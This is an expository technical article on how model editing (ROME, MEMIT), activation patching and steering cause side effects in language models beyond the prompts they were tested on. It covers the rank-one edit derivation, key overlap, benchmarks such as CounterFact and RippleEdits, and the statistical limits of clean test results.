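# Side effects of model editing, activation patching and steering outside the prompts they were tested on

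## What is changed in a model, and what is usually tested afterwards

Model editing, activation patching and steering change a language model directly, without rewording its prompt or training it again. Model editing rewrites a small part of the model's weights, the fixed numbers set during training, to alter a chosen fact or behaviour. Activation patching replaces an activation, one of the temporary numbers a model computes while it processes a text, with the corresponding activation from a different run. Steering adds a direction to the activations during generation to strengthen or weaken some behaviour. All three are called interventions. Researchers fit and test an intervention on a small family of prompts, but it can also change answers to very different prompts. Most of the controlled evidence of this comes from models with public weights and between 0.1 and 12 billion parameters,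 so how far it holds for larger systems is largely unknown.

In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) edited GPT-2-medium, an OpenAI model with 355 million parameters, so that it would place the Louvre in Rome. (Researchers often insert falsehoods so that they cannot mistake the effect of the edit for something the model learned in training.) When a prompt mentioned the Louvre and then continued with "Obama was born in", the edited model completed it with "Rome". Mentioning the Louvre also raised the scores of words related to Rome, such as "Vatican". These examples are hand-picked and don't show how often this happens. The usual test for edits cannot detect this kind of failure, partly because of what an edit changes and partly because of how researchers build the test.

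### How a transformer arrives at the next word

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The models discussed here are transformers, networks made of many layers stacked on one another. The model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Every layer then adds two further vectors to it. One comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the other from a small network, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, which processes each token's vector separately. With $h^{l}$ for the vector after layer $l$, $a^{l}$ for the attention output and $m^{l}$ for the MLP output, the rule is

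$$h^{l} = h^{l-1} + a^{l} + m^{l}.$$

The running sum is called the residual stream. Since layers only add to it, whatever an early layer adds stays available to all later ones unless something cancels it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and then the scores into probabilities that sum to one. A large enough rise in the logit for "Rome" will therefore push the probability of every other answer close to zero.

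Much of the work on editing relies on an interpretation of MLP layers that Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed and tested in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. An MLP layer consists of two matrices with a simple non-linear function between them. Each row of the first matrix acts as a key, which produces a larger coefficient the better it matches the incoming vector. Each key has a corresponding value, which is a row of the second matrix, and the layer's output is the sum of the values weighted by their coefficients. In a 16-layer model, Geva and colleagues sampled 160 of the 65,536 keys and had graduate students read the 25 text fragments that triggered each key most strongly. The students found at least one recurring pattern for every key. One key in the sixth layer responded to text about the military that ended in "base" or "bases", and one in the last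 layer responded to text about television shows.

The link from values to predictions is weaker. In the upper layers, a value's top-ranked word matched the word that followed the input that most strongly activated its key in about 3.5% of cases. This is far above chance (0.0004%) but too low for the layer to be a lookup table. The memories also act together. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 memories in a layer, and in at least 68% of examples the layer's top prediction differed from that of every memory in it. "Key-value memory" is thus a useful description of an MLP layer, as long as it is understood that the output is always a sum of many entries.

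### Editing, patching and steering

ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing, changes the second matrix of a single MLP layer. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method and treats a fact as belonging to the matrix as a whole, not to one row. To insert a fact, ROME first computes a key for the subject. It runs the model on short random texts that end in the subject's name and averages the vectors that reach the matrix at the name's last token. It then searches for a value, which is a vector that would make the model predict the new object if it were the layer's output at that token. The search penalizes changes to how the model completes "{subject} is a", so that the model should still describe the Louvre as a museum after an edit to its location. A closed-form formula then gives the change to the matrix that makes the key retrieve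 the new value.

ROME edits one fact at a time and was designed as a tool for studying how models store knowledge. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, which was also meant for practical uses, such as keeping a search model up to date with the news or teaching a model about a company's products without retraining it. MEMIT spreads each change over several MLP layers (the third to the eighth in GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model) and can insert thousands of facts at once.

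Activation patching, by contrast, is used to test an explanation. Suppose a researcher wants to know which part of a model recalls where a landmark stands. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure. The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and overwrites the activations at one chosen place with the saved ones. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that place carried information about the landmark. The researcher repeats this for every layer of interest. The pair of prompts determines what the experiment can find. For example, using activations from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would show where the model represents the language, not where it represents the landmark.

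Activation patching changes the model only during the run, so the main risk of a misleading patch is a wrong conclusion, which is easy to reach. Heimersheim and Nanda's discussion implies that a component can matter even when patching it leaves the output unchanged. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts the technique for non-experts, instead gives the rule that an unchanged output means the model encoded the relevant information elsewhere. If an output needs both component A and component B, copying the right activation into A alone has no effect on the output, because B still holds the wrong one. Redundancy can also hide a component's role when a researcher disables it. If either A or B is enough, disabling A may change little because B takes over, as some "backup" attention heads do in real models.

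*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) quantifies what patching one site at a time misses in an idealised setting, where the sites affect the output through a polynomial of degree three and their connections are affine (a linear map plus a constant). This method cannot detect 30.0% of the dimensions of the space of possible functions with two sites, and 71.4% with five. The figures match the share of terms in a cubic that involve more than one variable, which is three of ten terms with two variables and 40 of 56 with five. Real networks are not cubic polynomials, but the count gives a sense of how quickly joint effects come to outnumber separate ones as sites are added.

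Researchers can also use patching to decide which weights to edit. Meng, Bau and colleagues did this for their editing method, ROME, with a variant of patching that they named causal tracing. They scrambled the subject's tokens with random noise in the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL, which lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 facts. They then restored one internal state at a time. Restoring the state at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. They chose where ROME edits based on this result and further traces that pointed to the MLPs.

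Steering starts from two sets of activations. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, wrote pairs of prompts that contain the same multiple-choice question and differ only in the answer letter at the end, one letter standing for the behaviour in question and the other for its opposite. They took the difference between the two activations at the answer letter, at one layer, and averaged it over all pairs:

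$$v = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{D}\bigl(a(p, c_{+}) - a(p, c_{-})\bigr),$$

where $D$ is the set of pairs, $p$ the question and $c_{+}$ and $c_{-}$ the two answers. During generation they added a multiple of $v$ to the residual stream at every token after the user's prompt. Their example is sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Asked about a plan to eat only dessert at every meal, a Llama 2 model with seven billion parameters approved of it warmly when they added twice the sycophancy vector, and advised a balanced diet when they subtracted the same amount. The recipe has lasted: *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) still adopts the difference of means, as the simpler and well-supported choice among several.

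Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Weights to Activations* that steering, like fine-tuning and prompting, is a way to adapt a model for use, whereas patching is a similar operation used for analysis. This distinction matters for side effects because edits and steering vectors can both reach users. An edit stays until somebody undoes it, whereas the original model returns as soon as a steering vector is no longer added. While the vector is in place, though, it affects every answer, including answers to questions that nobody had in mind when they built it.

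### The usual tests, and one record in full

Researchers who edit a fact in a model normally test whether the edit worked, whether it holds when the prompt is reworded, and whether similar subjects are unchanged. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues give the example of an edit that makes Michael Jordan a baseball player. The model should now prefer "baseball" to "basketball" both on the edited prompt and when asked "What is Michael Jordan's sport?", but it should not also associate Kobe Bryant with baseball. Depending on the paper, the first property is called efficacy or reliability, the second generalization, and the third specificity or locality. *LOKI* (2026), which presents an editing method, still reports them as the three standard metrics.

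The most common source of test prompts is CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 records that Meng, Bau and colleagues released with ROME. In one record, the edit changes the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. To find neighbours, the researchers looked for other subjects for whom the old answer is true, in this case other native speakers of French, and asked about each using one of several stock phrasings.

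| Part of the record | Example prompts | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Edit (1 prompt) | "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is" | "English" more probable than "French" |
| Paraphrase (2 prompts) | "Danielle Darrieux, a native", after an unrelated sentence | "English" more probable than "French" |
| Neighbourhood (10 prompts) | "The native language of Montesquieu is"; "Michel Rocard is a native speaker of" | "French" more probable than "English" |

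The neighbourhood score is the share of neighbourhood prompts that pass. The ten prompts in this record cover only eight people, because the politician François Bayrou appears in three of them.

Neighbours are chosen close to the edited subject because tests on facts drawn from anywhere can miss damage. Meng, Bau and colleagues found this problem with zsRE, an older question-answering benchmark that measures specificity on such facts. After plain fine-tuning of one layer of GPT-2 XL, specificity on zsRE was 23.2%, against 24.2% for the unedited model. On CounterFact, the same technique lowered the neighbourhood score from 78.1% to 40.4%, so testing on zsRE alone would have missed extensive damage to what the model says about similar subjects.

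However, the neighbourhood prompts' closeness to the edited fact limits what they test. All ten in the Darrieux record concern the same relation, mother tongue, and have the same right answer. None covers another fact about Darrieux herself, and none mentions her in a sentence that then turns to someone else, as in the Louvre and Obama example. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues later built a harder version, CounterFact+, by putting the edited statement in front of each neighbourhood prompt. The score also compares only two tokens, so it doesn't show whether a third answer has become more likely than both.

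Many evaluations use teacher forcing to test whether an edit has worked. The tester supplies the correct answer token by token, which a user would not do, and checks at each step whether the model would have produced the next token. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that this overestimates how usable the edited knowledge is, because the model sees part of the correct answer while producing it.

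Steering has no equally settled set of tests. Panickssery and colleagues scored each behaviour on 50 multiple-choice questions that they had not used to build the vector, and had GPT-4 rate free-form answers for the behaviour on a scale of 1 to 10. To look for damage elsewhere, they used ten questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a benchmark of general knowledge and problem-solving, and found no significant effect. These checks are sensible but have two gaps. First, Panickssery and colleagues also used the 50 questions to find the best layer, so the questions were not strictly a held-out test, which uses only data that played no part in fitting or choosing the intervention. Second, a score on 570 knowledge questions gives little information about whether a vector for sycophancy also changes other behaviour, such as how often the model refuses a request.

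*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) similarly reports that researchers generally look for side effects after steering, usually on a few hand-picked metrics. Ostermann and colleagues, in their comparison of adaptation methods, rate specificity as commonly demonstrated for all the families of steering they consider. That rating reflects published results under standard settings, and if those settings cover few behaviours, it is weak evidence about the rest.

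### When other answers ought to change

An edit to one fact should often change others, so "nothing else changed" is often the wrong standard for judging it. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) point out in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* that if Lionel Messi now plays for Inter Miami, then the league he plays in has changed too, and probably the country he lives in. They call the further facts that must change along with an edit its ripple effect. Its size varies a great deal. Moving the city of Rome to France would change the country of the Colosseum, the language of the city's inhabitants and much else, whereas giving the musician Prince a new sibling should have mostly local consequences.

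A side effect is a change in behaviour that the intervention was not meant to cause and that does not follow from its purpose. If a model is edited to place the Louvre in Rome, a recommendation of the museum to a visitor staying near the Colosseum follows from the edit, but an answer that Obama was born in Rome is a side effect.

Cohen and colleagues turned the idea into a benchmark, RippleEdits, with six criteria. Take an edit that gives Prince a new brother, Nicholas Carminowe. Four of the criteria concern answers that should change:

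- Prince must now appear among Carminowe's siblings, because the relation is symmetric.
- Carminowe's profession must count among the professions of Prince's siblings.
- A question about the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince, must lead to Carminowe.
- The edit must hold when the question uses Prince's full name.

The other two concern answers that should stay as they were. Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sister, and his mother is still his mother.

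The results were poor both for answers that should have changed and for answers that should have stayed the same. Cohen and colleagues included only successful edits and only questions that the unedited model had answered correctly. After ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, the model correctly answered 26.5% of the questions about logical consequences and about 38% of those that required combining the edit with another fact. It correctly answered only 37.6% of the questions about other facts concerning the edited subject, such as Prince's mother, although the edit gave no reason for those answers to change. CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts would not have revealed this loss, because they always concern different subjects.

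In a sample of 200 failures with ROME on the same model, the model still gave the old answer in 27%, so most of the errors were not cases in which the edit had failed to spread. It avoided an answer in 31%, with phrases such as "a mystery", and produced a wrong name or unrelated text in 42%. Cohen and colleagues also tried a much simpler method, leaving the weights unchanged and putting the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that". With this method, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 29 points higher on average than it did with ROME. It seems that the model could infer many of the consequences of a fact when the fact was in the prompt, and that the weight edit did not make the fact available to the same reasoning.

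Some editing studies have since added a fourth measure to the usual three. *Merging Methods for Multilingual Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, reports portability, the accuracy on questions one step of reasoning away from the edit. RippleEdits tests facts no more than two steps away. It does not check, for example, that an edit to the capital of France leaves the model's answer about the population of Poland unchanged, and Cohen and colleagues see no obvious way to decide automatically whether a given edit should affect each distant fact. This is even harder to decide for steering. A database can supply the relatives of Prince, but there is no comparable list of what follows from being less sycophantic. A less sycophantic model should probably criticize a user's essay more bluntly, but whether its tone should also be colder depends on what the person steering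 it wanted.

### Measuring a change in the whole distribution

A test that compares two tokens can miss a change in all the others. The usual remedy is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. With $P(w)$ for the probability of token $w$ before an intervention and $P^{*}(w)$ for its probability afterwards, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, P^{*}) = \sum_{w} P(w)\,\log\frac{P(w)}{P^{*}(w)}.$$

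Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three tokens, and a researcher gives it the prompt about Montesquieu's native language before and after the Darrieux edit.

| Token | Before | After | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.173 |
| English | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.277 |
| Latin | 0.20 | 0.50 | −0.183 |

The contributions to the KL divergence, in natural logarithms, add up to 0.267. This prompt passes on the neighbourhood score because "French" is still more probable than "English". The gap between those two is also unchanged, at 0.40 in both columns. But the model's most probable answer is now "Latin", and only the KL divergence, of the three measures, shows a change.

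The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree on every token and positive otherwise. It depends on the order of the distributions, so it is not a true distance. Exchanging "before" and "after" in the same table gives 0.259. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues average the divergence over neighbourhood prompts to measure specificity. ROME already includes a KL penalty, but it only limits changes on one prompt about the edited subject, "{subject} is a", while the method computes the new value.

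The divergence does not measure whether a change is for the worse. A model that starts to put "the" before its answers will show a positive divergence even if every answer remains correct. The desirable value also depends on the prompt. It is zero or close to zero for a prompt about Montesquieu, but for a question about the language in which Danielle Darrieux learned her first words, a value of zero would mean that the edit had not carried over to one of its consequences.

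## Why a change fitted to a few prompts reaches others

ROME stores a new fact by changing one matrix, which the model applies to every token it reads. An edit about the Louvre therefore also changes the layer's output for tokens unrelated to museums. The change can be large or tiny, and an exact formula for its size follows in a few lines from the problem that ROME solves.

### The problem that ROME solves

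Meng and colleagues treat the matrix $W$ as a memory that turns keys into values. Let the columns of $K$ be all the keys stored in it, and the columns of $V$ the corresponding values. They assume that training has made $W$ the best possible fit, meaning the matrix with the smallest sum of squared errors, $\|WK - V\|^2$. Setting the derivative of this sum to zero gives

$$WKK^{\top} = VK^{\top}.$$

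An edit adds one requirement: the new matrix $\hat{W}$ must turn the subject's key $k_*$ into exactly the new value $v_*$. Many matrices do this, and ROME picks the one that fits the old memories best:

$$\min_{\hat{W}} \|\hat{W}K - V\|^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad \hat{W}k_* = v_*.$$

The textbook tool for finding a minimum under a constraint is a Lagrange multiplier, here an unknown vector $\Lambda$. It adds a term to the earlier condition:

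$$\hat{W}KK^{\top} = VK^{\top} + \Lambda k_*^{\top}.$$

Subtracting the first condition from this one removes $V$. With $C$ for $KK^{\top}$, what remains is

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}.$$

The correction is a column multiplied by a row, which makes it a matrix of rank one and gives the method its name. To find $\Lambda$, one applies $\hat{W}$ to $k_*$ and requires the result to be $v_*$:

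$$\Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}.$$

Nobody has a list of the keys a model has stored, but the solution needs only $C$, the matrix of their second moments, which describes how strongly the keys extend in each direction. Meng and colleagues estimated $C$ by running the model on random Wikipedia articles and collecting 100,000 of the input vectors to the weight matrix being edited, from all kinds of tokens, not only names. So the "old memories" that ROME is meant to preserve are, in practice, the keys that occur in Wikipedia. Keys from computer code or casual chat count only to the extent that they resemble keys from Wikipedia articles.

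### What another key receives

Let $k$ be any other key that reaches the layer. The edit changes the layer's output for it by

$$\hat{W}k - Wk = \frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}\,(v_* - Wk_*).$$

The vector in brackets is the change ROME made for the edited subject. Every other key receives the same vector, multiplied by the fraction in front of it. The fraction is 1 for the edited key and 0 for a key the edit does not affect. It can also be negative, or exceed 1 for a long key that points in a similar direction. The formula follows from the correction alone, so it holds even if $W$ was not a perfect fit.

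Suppose keys have only two coordinates and the edited key is $k_* = (1,1)$. If $C$ is the identity matrix, the denominator is 2, and the keys $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ each have an overlap of 1 with the edited key, so each receives half of the change. Now let $C$ be the diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 1. Then $C^{-1}k_*$ is $(0.25, 1)$ and the denominator is 1.25, so $(1,0)$ receives 20% of the change and $(0,1)$ receives 80%.

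| Key | Share of the change, $C$ = identity | Share of the change, $C$ = diag(4, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the edited key | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.8 |

A sample of five keys, four equal to $(1,0)$ and one equal to $(0,1)$, would produce this second $C$. These two distinct keys add up to the edited key, and a matrix turns a sum of keys into the sum of their outputs, so their shares of the change must add up to 1 and at least one key's output must change. ROME minimizes the sum of squared changes over the sample. An equal split would give $5 \times 0.5^2 = 1.25$, whereas the unequal one gives $4 \times 0.2^2 + 0.8^2 = 0.8$. The method thus changes outputs less for directions that are common in the sample and more for rare ones, and a direction that is rare in Wikipedia may be common in what users write.

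The code that Meng and colleagues first released for ROME differs from their published formula. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, found that the code mixed two versions of the subject's key, one averaged over random preceding texts and one taken from the prompt alone. The denominator then measures the overlap between two different vectors, so it can come close to zero and make the correction very large. Gupta and colleagues traced "disabling edits" to this mismatch. After a single edit of this kind, a model could do little more than repeat a word. With one consistent key, the neighbourhood score over 5,000 separate edits rose from 75.8% to 80.6% in GPT-J, but only from 75.8% to 76.4% in GPT-2 XL. Some of the damage in early studies of ROME may therefore come from the code rather than the method.

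### How much keys overlap in real models

*Knowledge in Superposition* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) derives the same fraction and gives it a geometric meaning. Whitening rescales the space of keys so that the sample extends equally in every direction. The fraction is then the dot product of the two rescaled keys, divided by the squared length of the edited one. It is zero only if the rescaled keys are at right angles. A space with $d$ dimensions has at most $d$ directions that are all at right angles to one another, so if a layer stores more than $d$ facts, some of their keys must overlap, which researchers call superposition.

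Hu and colleagues computed the overlap fraction for every pair of 128 subjects from CounterFact, in every layer of 11 models with up to 13 billion parameters. Most values were close to zero, but a few pairs overlapped far more than the rest. Within a model family, larger models had more values near zero. *AnyEdit++* (2026), which concerns edits to long texts, bounds the interference between simultaneous edits by a sum of similar pairwise overlaps, so a few pairs with large overlaps can make up most of that sum.

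The tail includes some unexpected pairs. In the first layer of GPT-J, the fraction was 1.00 for the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky, so an edit there that made French the mother tongue of one would do the same for the other. It was also 1.00 for Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X 10.1. Hu and colleagues explain such pairs by a relation in meaning. A simpler explanation may be that the names in each pair end alike, since the key comes from the last token of the name and, at the first layer, that token has taken in little information from earlier ones. If so, these cases are weak evidence about the middle layers, where ROME makes its edits.

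The two operating systems still illustrate a weakness of the usual test, which chooses neighbours only by how similar their answers are and ignores how similar their keys are. For an edit that changes the maker of Windows 8.1, CounterFact's neighbours would be other Microsoft products. They would not include Mac OS X 10.1, even if its key were identical to the edited one.

### When an edit can leave other keys alone

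Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Hidden Instabilities in Model Editing via Uncertainty Quantification*, argue for a general result: least-squares edits cannot, in general, isolate the target from unrelated activations. They assume that the edit changes a single linear layer while everything else in the model stays fixed, and that the correction has the low-rank form

$$\Delta W = UV^{\top}.$$

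The columns of $V$ are the directions in the space of keys to which the edit responds, and the columns of $U$ are what it writes in response. In ROME there is one column of each, $C^{-1}k_*$ and $\Lambda$. To protect a key $z$ means to keep the layer's output for it exactly as it was. The edit changes that output by $U(V^{\top}z)$, and the size of this change obeys

$$\|\Delta W z\| \le \|U\|\,\|V^{\top}z\|.$$

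Only keys at right angles to every column of $V$ are therefore safe. Gu and colleagues argue that the correction cannot be chosen to make all the keys one cares about safe. They combine the aim of the edit with a penalty for disturbing a set of protected keys. At the best compromise, the gradients of the two must cancel. The edit's gradient involves only $k_*$, while the penalty's is a sum over all the protected keys. They conclude that, for a rank-one edit, the gradients can cancel only if every protected key lies on the same line as $k_*$. Independent random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions practically never lie on the same line.

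This last step is stronger than the algebra justifies. The gradient that Gu and colleagues write down is for a penalty on the size of the protected outputs, not on their distance from the original outputs. A penalty on the distance would have zero gradient whenever the edit left the outputs for the protected keys unchanged, so there would be nothing to cancel. The correct condition is less strict, because a correction can produce any desired value for $k_*$ without changing the outputs for a set of protected keys, as long as $k_*$ is not a weighted sum of those keys. In the two-coordinate example, a correction that responds only to the second coordinate leaves the output for $(1,0)$ unchanged but applies the full change to $(0,1)$. If both keys need protection, no correction works, because the edited key is a weighted sum of them.

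*EvoEdit* (2025) shows that if an editing method projects its corrections exactly away from a limited set of protected keys, later edits leave that set untouched. If the projection is approximate, the approximation error limits the interference. Whether the impossibility result applies therefore depends on how many keys one wants to protect. A layer with 14,336 coordinates has plenty of room to protect a few hundred facts. But once the protected keys include 14,336 that are linearly independent, every possible key is a weighted sum of them, so any edit disturbs at least one.

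Gu and colleagues examined how close AlphaEdit comes to this limit. AlphaEdit projects each correction so that it should not affect a set of protected keys. In five layers, they found that the matrices used for the projection had ranks between 14,293 and 14,326 out of 14,336. They conclude in the main text that the projection protects very few directions, but in an appendix they conclude that the protected keys fill almost the whole space and leave hardly any room for new knowledge. These conclusions cannot both be true of the same matrix. Either would be bad for the method, because an edit needs directions to write in, and the method cannot protect those directions.

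They also tried a preservation penalty with ROME on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, using five protected entities. When the penalty's weight exceeded 0.05, the search for an edit did not converge within 1,000 steps. Five entities leave thousands of directions free, so the failure probably reflects how the search balances making the edit against preserving those entities, rather than a mathematical impossibility.

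None of this proves that the harm is large, because the inequality only sets an upper limit on how much an output can change. The argument from random directions even suggests that the typical harm is small, since such directions are nearly always close to perpendicular. In 14,336 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two of them is typically about 0.008, so a randomly placed key of similar length would receive less than 1% of the change. This agrees with the many values near zero that Hu and colleagues measured, but those measurements also have a heavy tail, which shows that real keys are not placed at random.

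Gu and colleagues' measurements after one edit also support this. With ROME, the unintended changes to activations had lengths of roughly 2.5 to 3.5, compared with a typical activation length of about 64. Removing ROME's KL penalty lowered locality only from 98.39% to 98.28%. They infer that the interference is too small for standard metrics to detect, and they find that it grows as edits accumulate. The interference from a single edit may also be too small to matter, and the theorem does not establish whether it is.

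### Steering has no key

An edit has a stronger effect on some keys than on others, but standard steering adds the same vector to the model's hidden state at every step of generation. *GAPS* (2026) takes this form of steering as its starting point. In the leakage formula, every steered token receives a share of 1, even when the text is unrelated to the behaviour being steered.

*What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) shows how this carries over into later layers. An attention head has one part that determines which tokens to copy from and another that determines what to copy. The steering vector's direct contribution through the second part is the same for every input. In experiments on steering refusal, freezing the first part in every layer reduced the effect of steering by only about 9%, so most of the effect on refusal does not depend on the vector changing which tokens the heads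 copy from.

Some steering methods add the vector to only some of the tokens. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) compares four options from earlier work: all tokens of the prompt, only its last token, all tokens of the output, or all tokens of both. The choice affects how strong the vector can be before the model's text breaks down. For a Gemma model, the largest steering factor in the experiments was 3 when the vector was added to all tokens and 50 when it was added only to the last prompt token. The choice of position determines where in a text the vector acts, but it does not restrict the vector to texts on a particular subject.

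Some newer methods add the missing condition. *GAPS* uses gates, which switch steering on or off according to the current hidden state. One of its gates steers a coordinate only when its current value is more typical of examples of the unwanted behaviour than of examples of the wanted one. The gate acts somewhat like a key, which again raises the question of how it responds to texts unlike the examples used to fit it. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) instead steers each position with a fixed probability. This reduces the total amount of steering, but because the probability doesn't depend on the text, an unrelated question receives as much steering on average as a relevant one.

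The effect of a constant shift, however, depends on how likely the answer already was. Suppose an intervention raises the logit of one answer by 2 relative to all others, which multiplies its odds by about 7.4. An answer at 50% probability rises to 88%, which would often change what the model writes, while an answer at 0.1% rises only to 0.7%, which almost never would. The same holds for a leak from a weight edit. Side effects of either kind should appear first where the model was already undecided, so a test made up of questions it answers very confidently will tend to miss them.

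### What a test without failures can rule out

Since the algebra does not guarantee that a change stays local, researchers have to rely on tests, and probability theory puts a limit on what a clean result can show. Suppose that an edited model fails on a fraction $f$ of prompts. The chance that $n$ independently drawn prompts all pass is $(1-f)^n$. Any failure rate for which this chance is below 5% is one that a clean test rules out with 95% confidence. Solving for the borderline case gives

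$$(1-f)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

A hundred prompts without a failure rule out failure rates above roughly 3%. Ten prompts, the number in a CounterFact record, rule out only rates above 26% by the exact formula. Even that overstates what ten prompts can show, because prompts within a record are not independent. A test without failures on the Darrieux record provides some assurance about native speakers of French but hardly any about native speakers of German, whom an edit that promotes "English" might also affect.

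The bound applies only to the distribution the test prompts are drawn from. Suppose an edit completely breaks the model's answers about chemistry, which make up 2% of what users ask for. The chance of missing this failure depends on where the test prompts come from.

| Number of test prompts | Chance of a miss, prompts drawn at random from all use | Chance of a miss, neighbourhood prompts that never enter the domain |
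|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 100% |
| 100 | 13% | 100% |
| 300 | 0.2% | 100% |

Adding more prompts helps with the cases in the middle column but not with those in the last. CounterFact contains 82,650 neighbourhood prompts, but a single rule selected them all, so having that many does not protect against a failure that the rule excludes.

Tests miss failures partly because test prompts differ from real ones. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) identifies a second reason, which is that models in use answer far more queries than anybody tests. Even if 1,000 prompts drawn at random from real use all pass, the true failure rate could still be close to 0.3%, or about 3,000 failures in a million queries.

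An edit can ruin a model's performance in one domain while barely changing its average score, even when the test includes that domain. For example, a model might score 80% on a test of 1,000 questions, 20 of them about chemistry. If an edit makes it fail all 20, including 16 it had answered correctly, its overall score falls to 78.4%. The usual margin of error for a single score on this test is about 2.5 points, so the drop could be mistaken for noise. A small improvement elsewhere could cancel it. A researcher who compares the answers question by question would find 16 new errors, all in chemistry.

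The average KL divergence has the same weakness. It is 0.06 when the divergence is 3 on 2% of the prompts and zero on the rest, and also when the divergence is 0.06 on every prompt. The average alone therefore cannot distinguish a model that is badly damaged on one subject from a model that has changed slightly everywhere. Reporting the largest values, or a separate average for each domain, would distinguish them if the test includes prompts from the affected domain.

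This matters because language models' failures tend to cluster. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) tested models without interventions on question templates with varying details and found that errors were concentrated on particular inputs. The concentration was stronger when the final answer was a majority vote over more attempts, since voting removes occasional errors and leaves consistent ones. Because the models had no interventions, the result shows only that clustered failure is common, not that edits cause it.

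### What the derivation leaves open

The leakage formula gives the effect of an edit on any key, but not which keys occur together in practice. Anyone with the model's weights, the edited key and $C$ can compute the fraction for a given token in a given prompt, but not in advance for every prompt that users will write. The measurements by Hu and colleagues cover 128 subjects from one dataset and have a heavy tail, so the few pairs with large overlaps matter most, and a small sample is likely to miss them.

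The formula also ends at the edited layer. What happens next depends on how later layers respond to an altered output. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, argue that they may be sensitive to surprisingly small changes. Along some directions, a layer's outputs normally vary a great deal, and along others hardly at all. For each direction they divide the change caused by an edit by the usual size of the outputs in that direction:

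$$R = \frac{\text{change caused by the edit}}{\text{usual size before the edit}}.$$

$R$ is the size of a change divided by the usual size of outputs in the same direction, so a change of 0.1 gives an $R$ of 0.01 where outputs usually have a size of 10, and an $R$ of 10 where they usually have a size of 0.01. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a single edit often pushed $R$ above 1 in many directions. The later layers then receive values in these directions unlike those they handled in training. This problem also arises in activation patching.

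But Ren and colleagues add that a large $R$ does not by itself mean that the model behaves badly. Later layers may not use a direction in which a layer barely varies. Over a series of edits with ROME, specificity was lower at steps with larger relative changes (rank correlation −0.91), but AlphaEdit showed no such relation (0.03). Whether a distorted direction matters seems to depend on the method, and perhaps on which directions it distorts.

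The Louvre and Obama example shows how much can depend on the later layers, because this failure does not require the two names' keys to overlap. The prompt contains the word "Louvre", so the edited layer retrieves the new value there in full, as ROME is designed to do. Attention in later layers then wrongly carries that value forward to a question about somebody else. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) argues that ROME and MEMIT change an answer through excessive attention to the edited subject. A single mask, trained on a small set of edits to suppress this attention, restored the original fact for over 80% of those edits and 70% of edits not used in training.

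If that is right, even an edit with no overlap could fail whenever its subject appears in a prompt about something else. Neighbourhood prompts do not cover this case.

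## The same edited models on harder test prompts

Researchers can find out what a test misses by keeping the edited model the same and changing only the test. If the model passes one set of prompts and fails another, the difference must come from the prompts or the scoring. They first tried this by hand on models edited with ROME, and later built benchmarks large enough to give failure rates.

### Probing by hand in 2022

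Thibodeau (2022), in *But is it really in Rome*, tested ROME edits, mostly on GPT-2 but also a few on GPT-J. After an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model gave directions to the tower that led past the Colosseum. But the edit worked only if the prompt named the tower. The edited model completed "The famous tower in Rome is called the" with "Colosseum", and it still completed "The famous tower in Paris is called the" with "Eiffel Tower". In one run it then added that the tower was in Rome, presumably because its own output now contained the tower's name.

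An edit that changed Jeff Bezos's mother tongue to French gave similar results. The model answered "French" whenever the prompt contained his name, and it sometimes also falsely said he was born in Paris or Quebec. When Thibodeau asked about the founder of Amazon instead, the model answered "Spanish". The edit thus didn't carry over to another description of the same person, yet it sometimes changed his birthplace, which a mother tongue does not determine.

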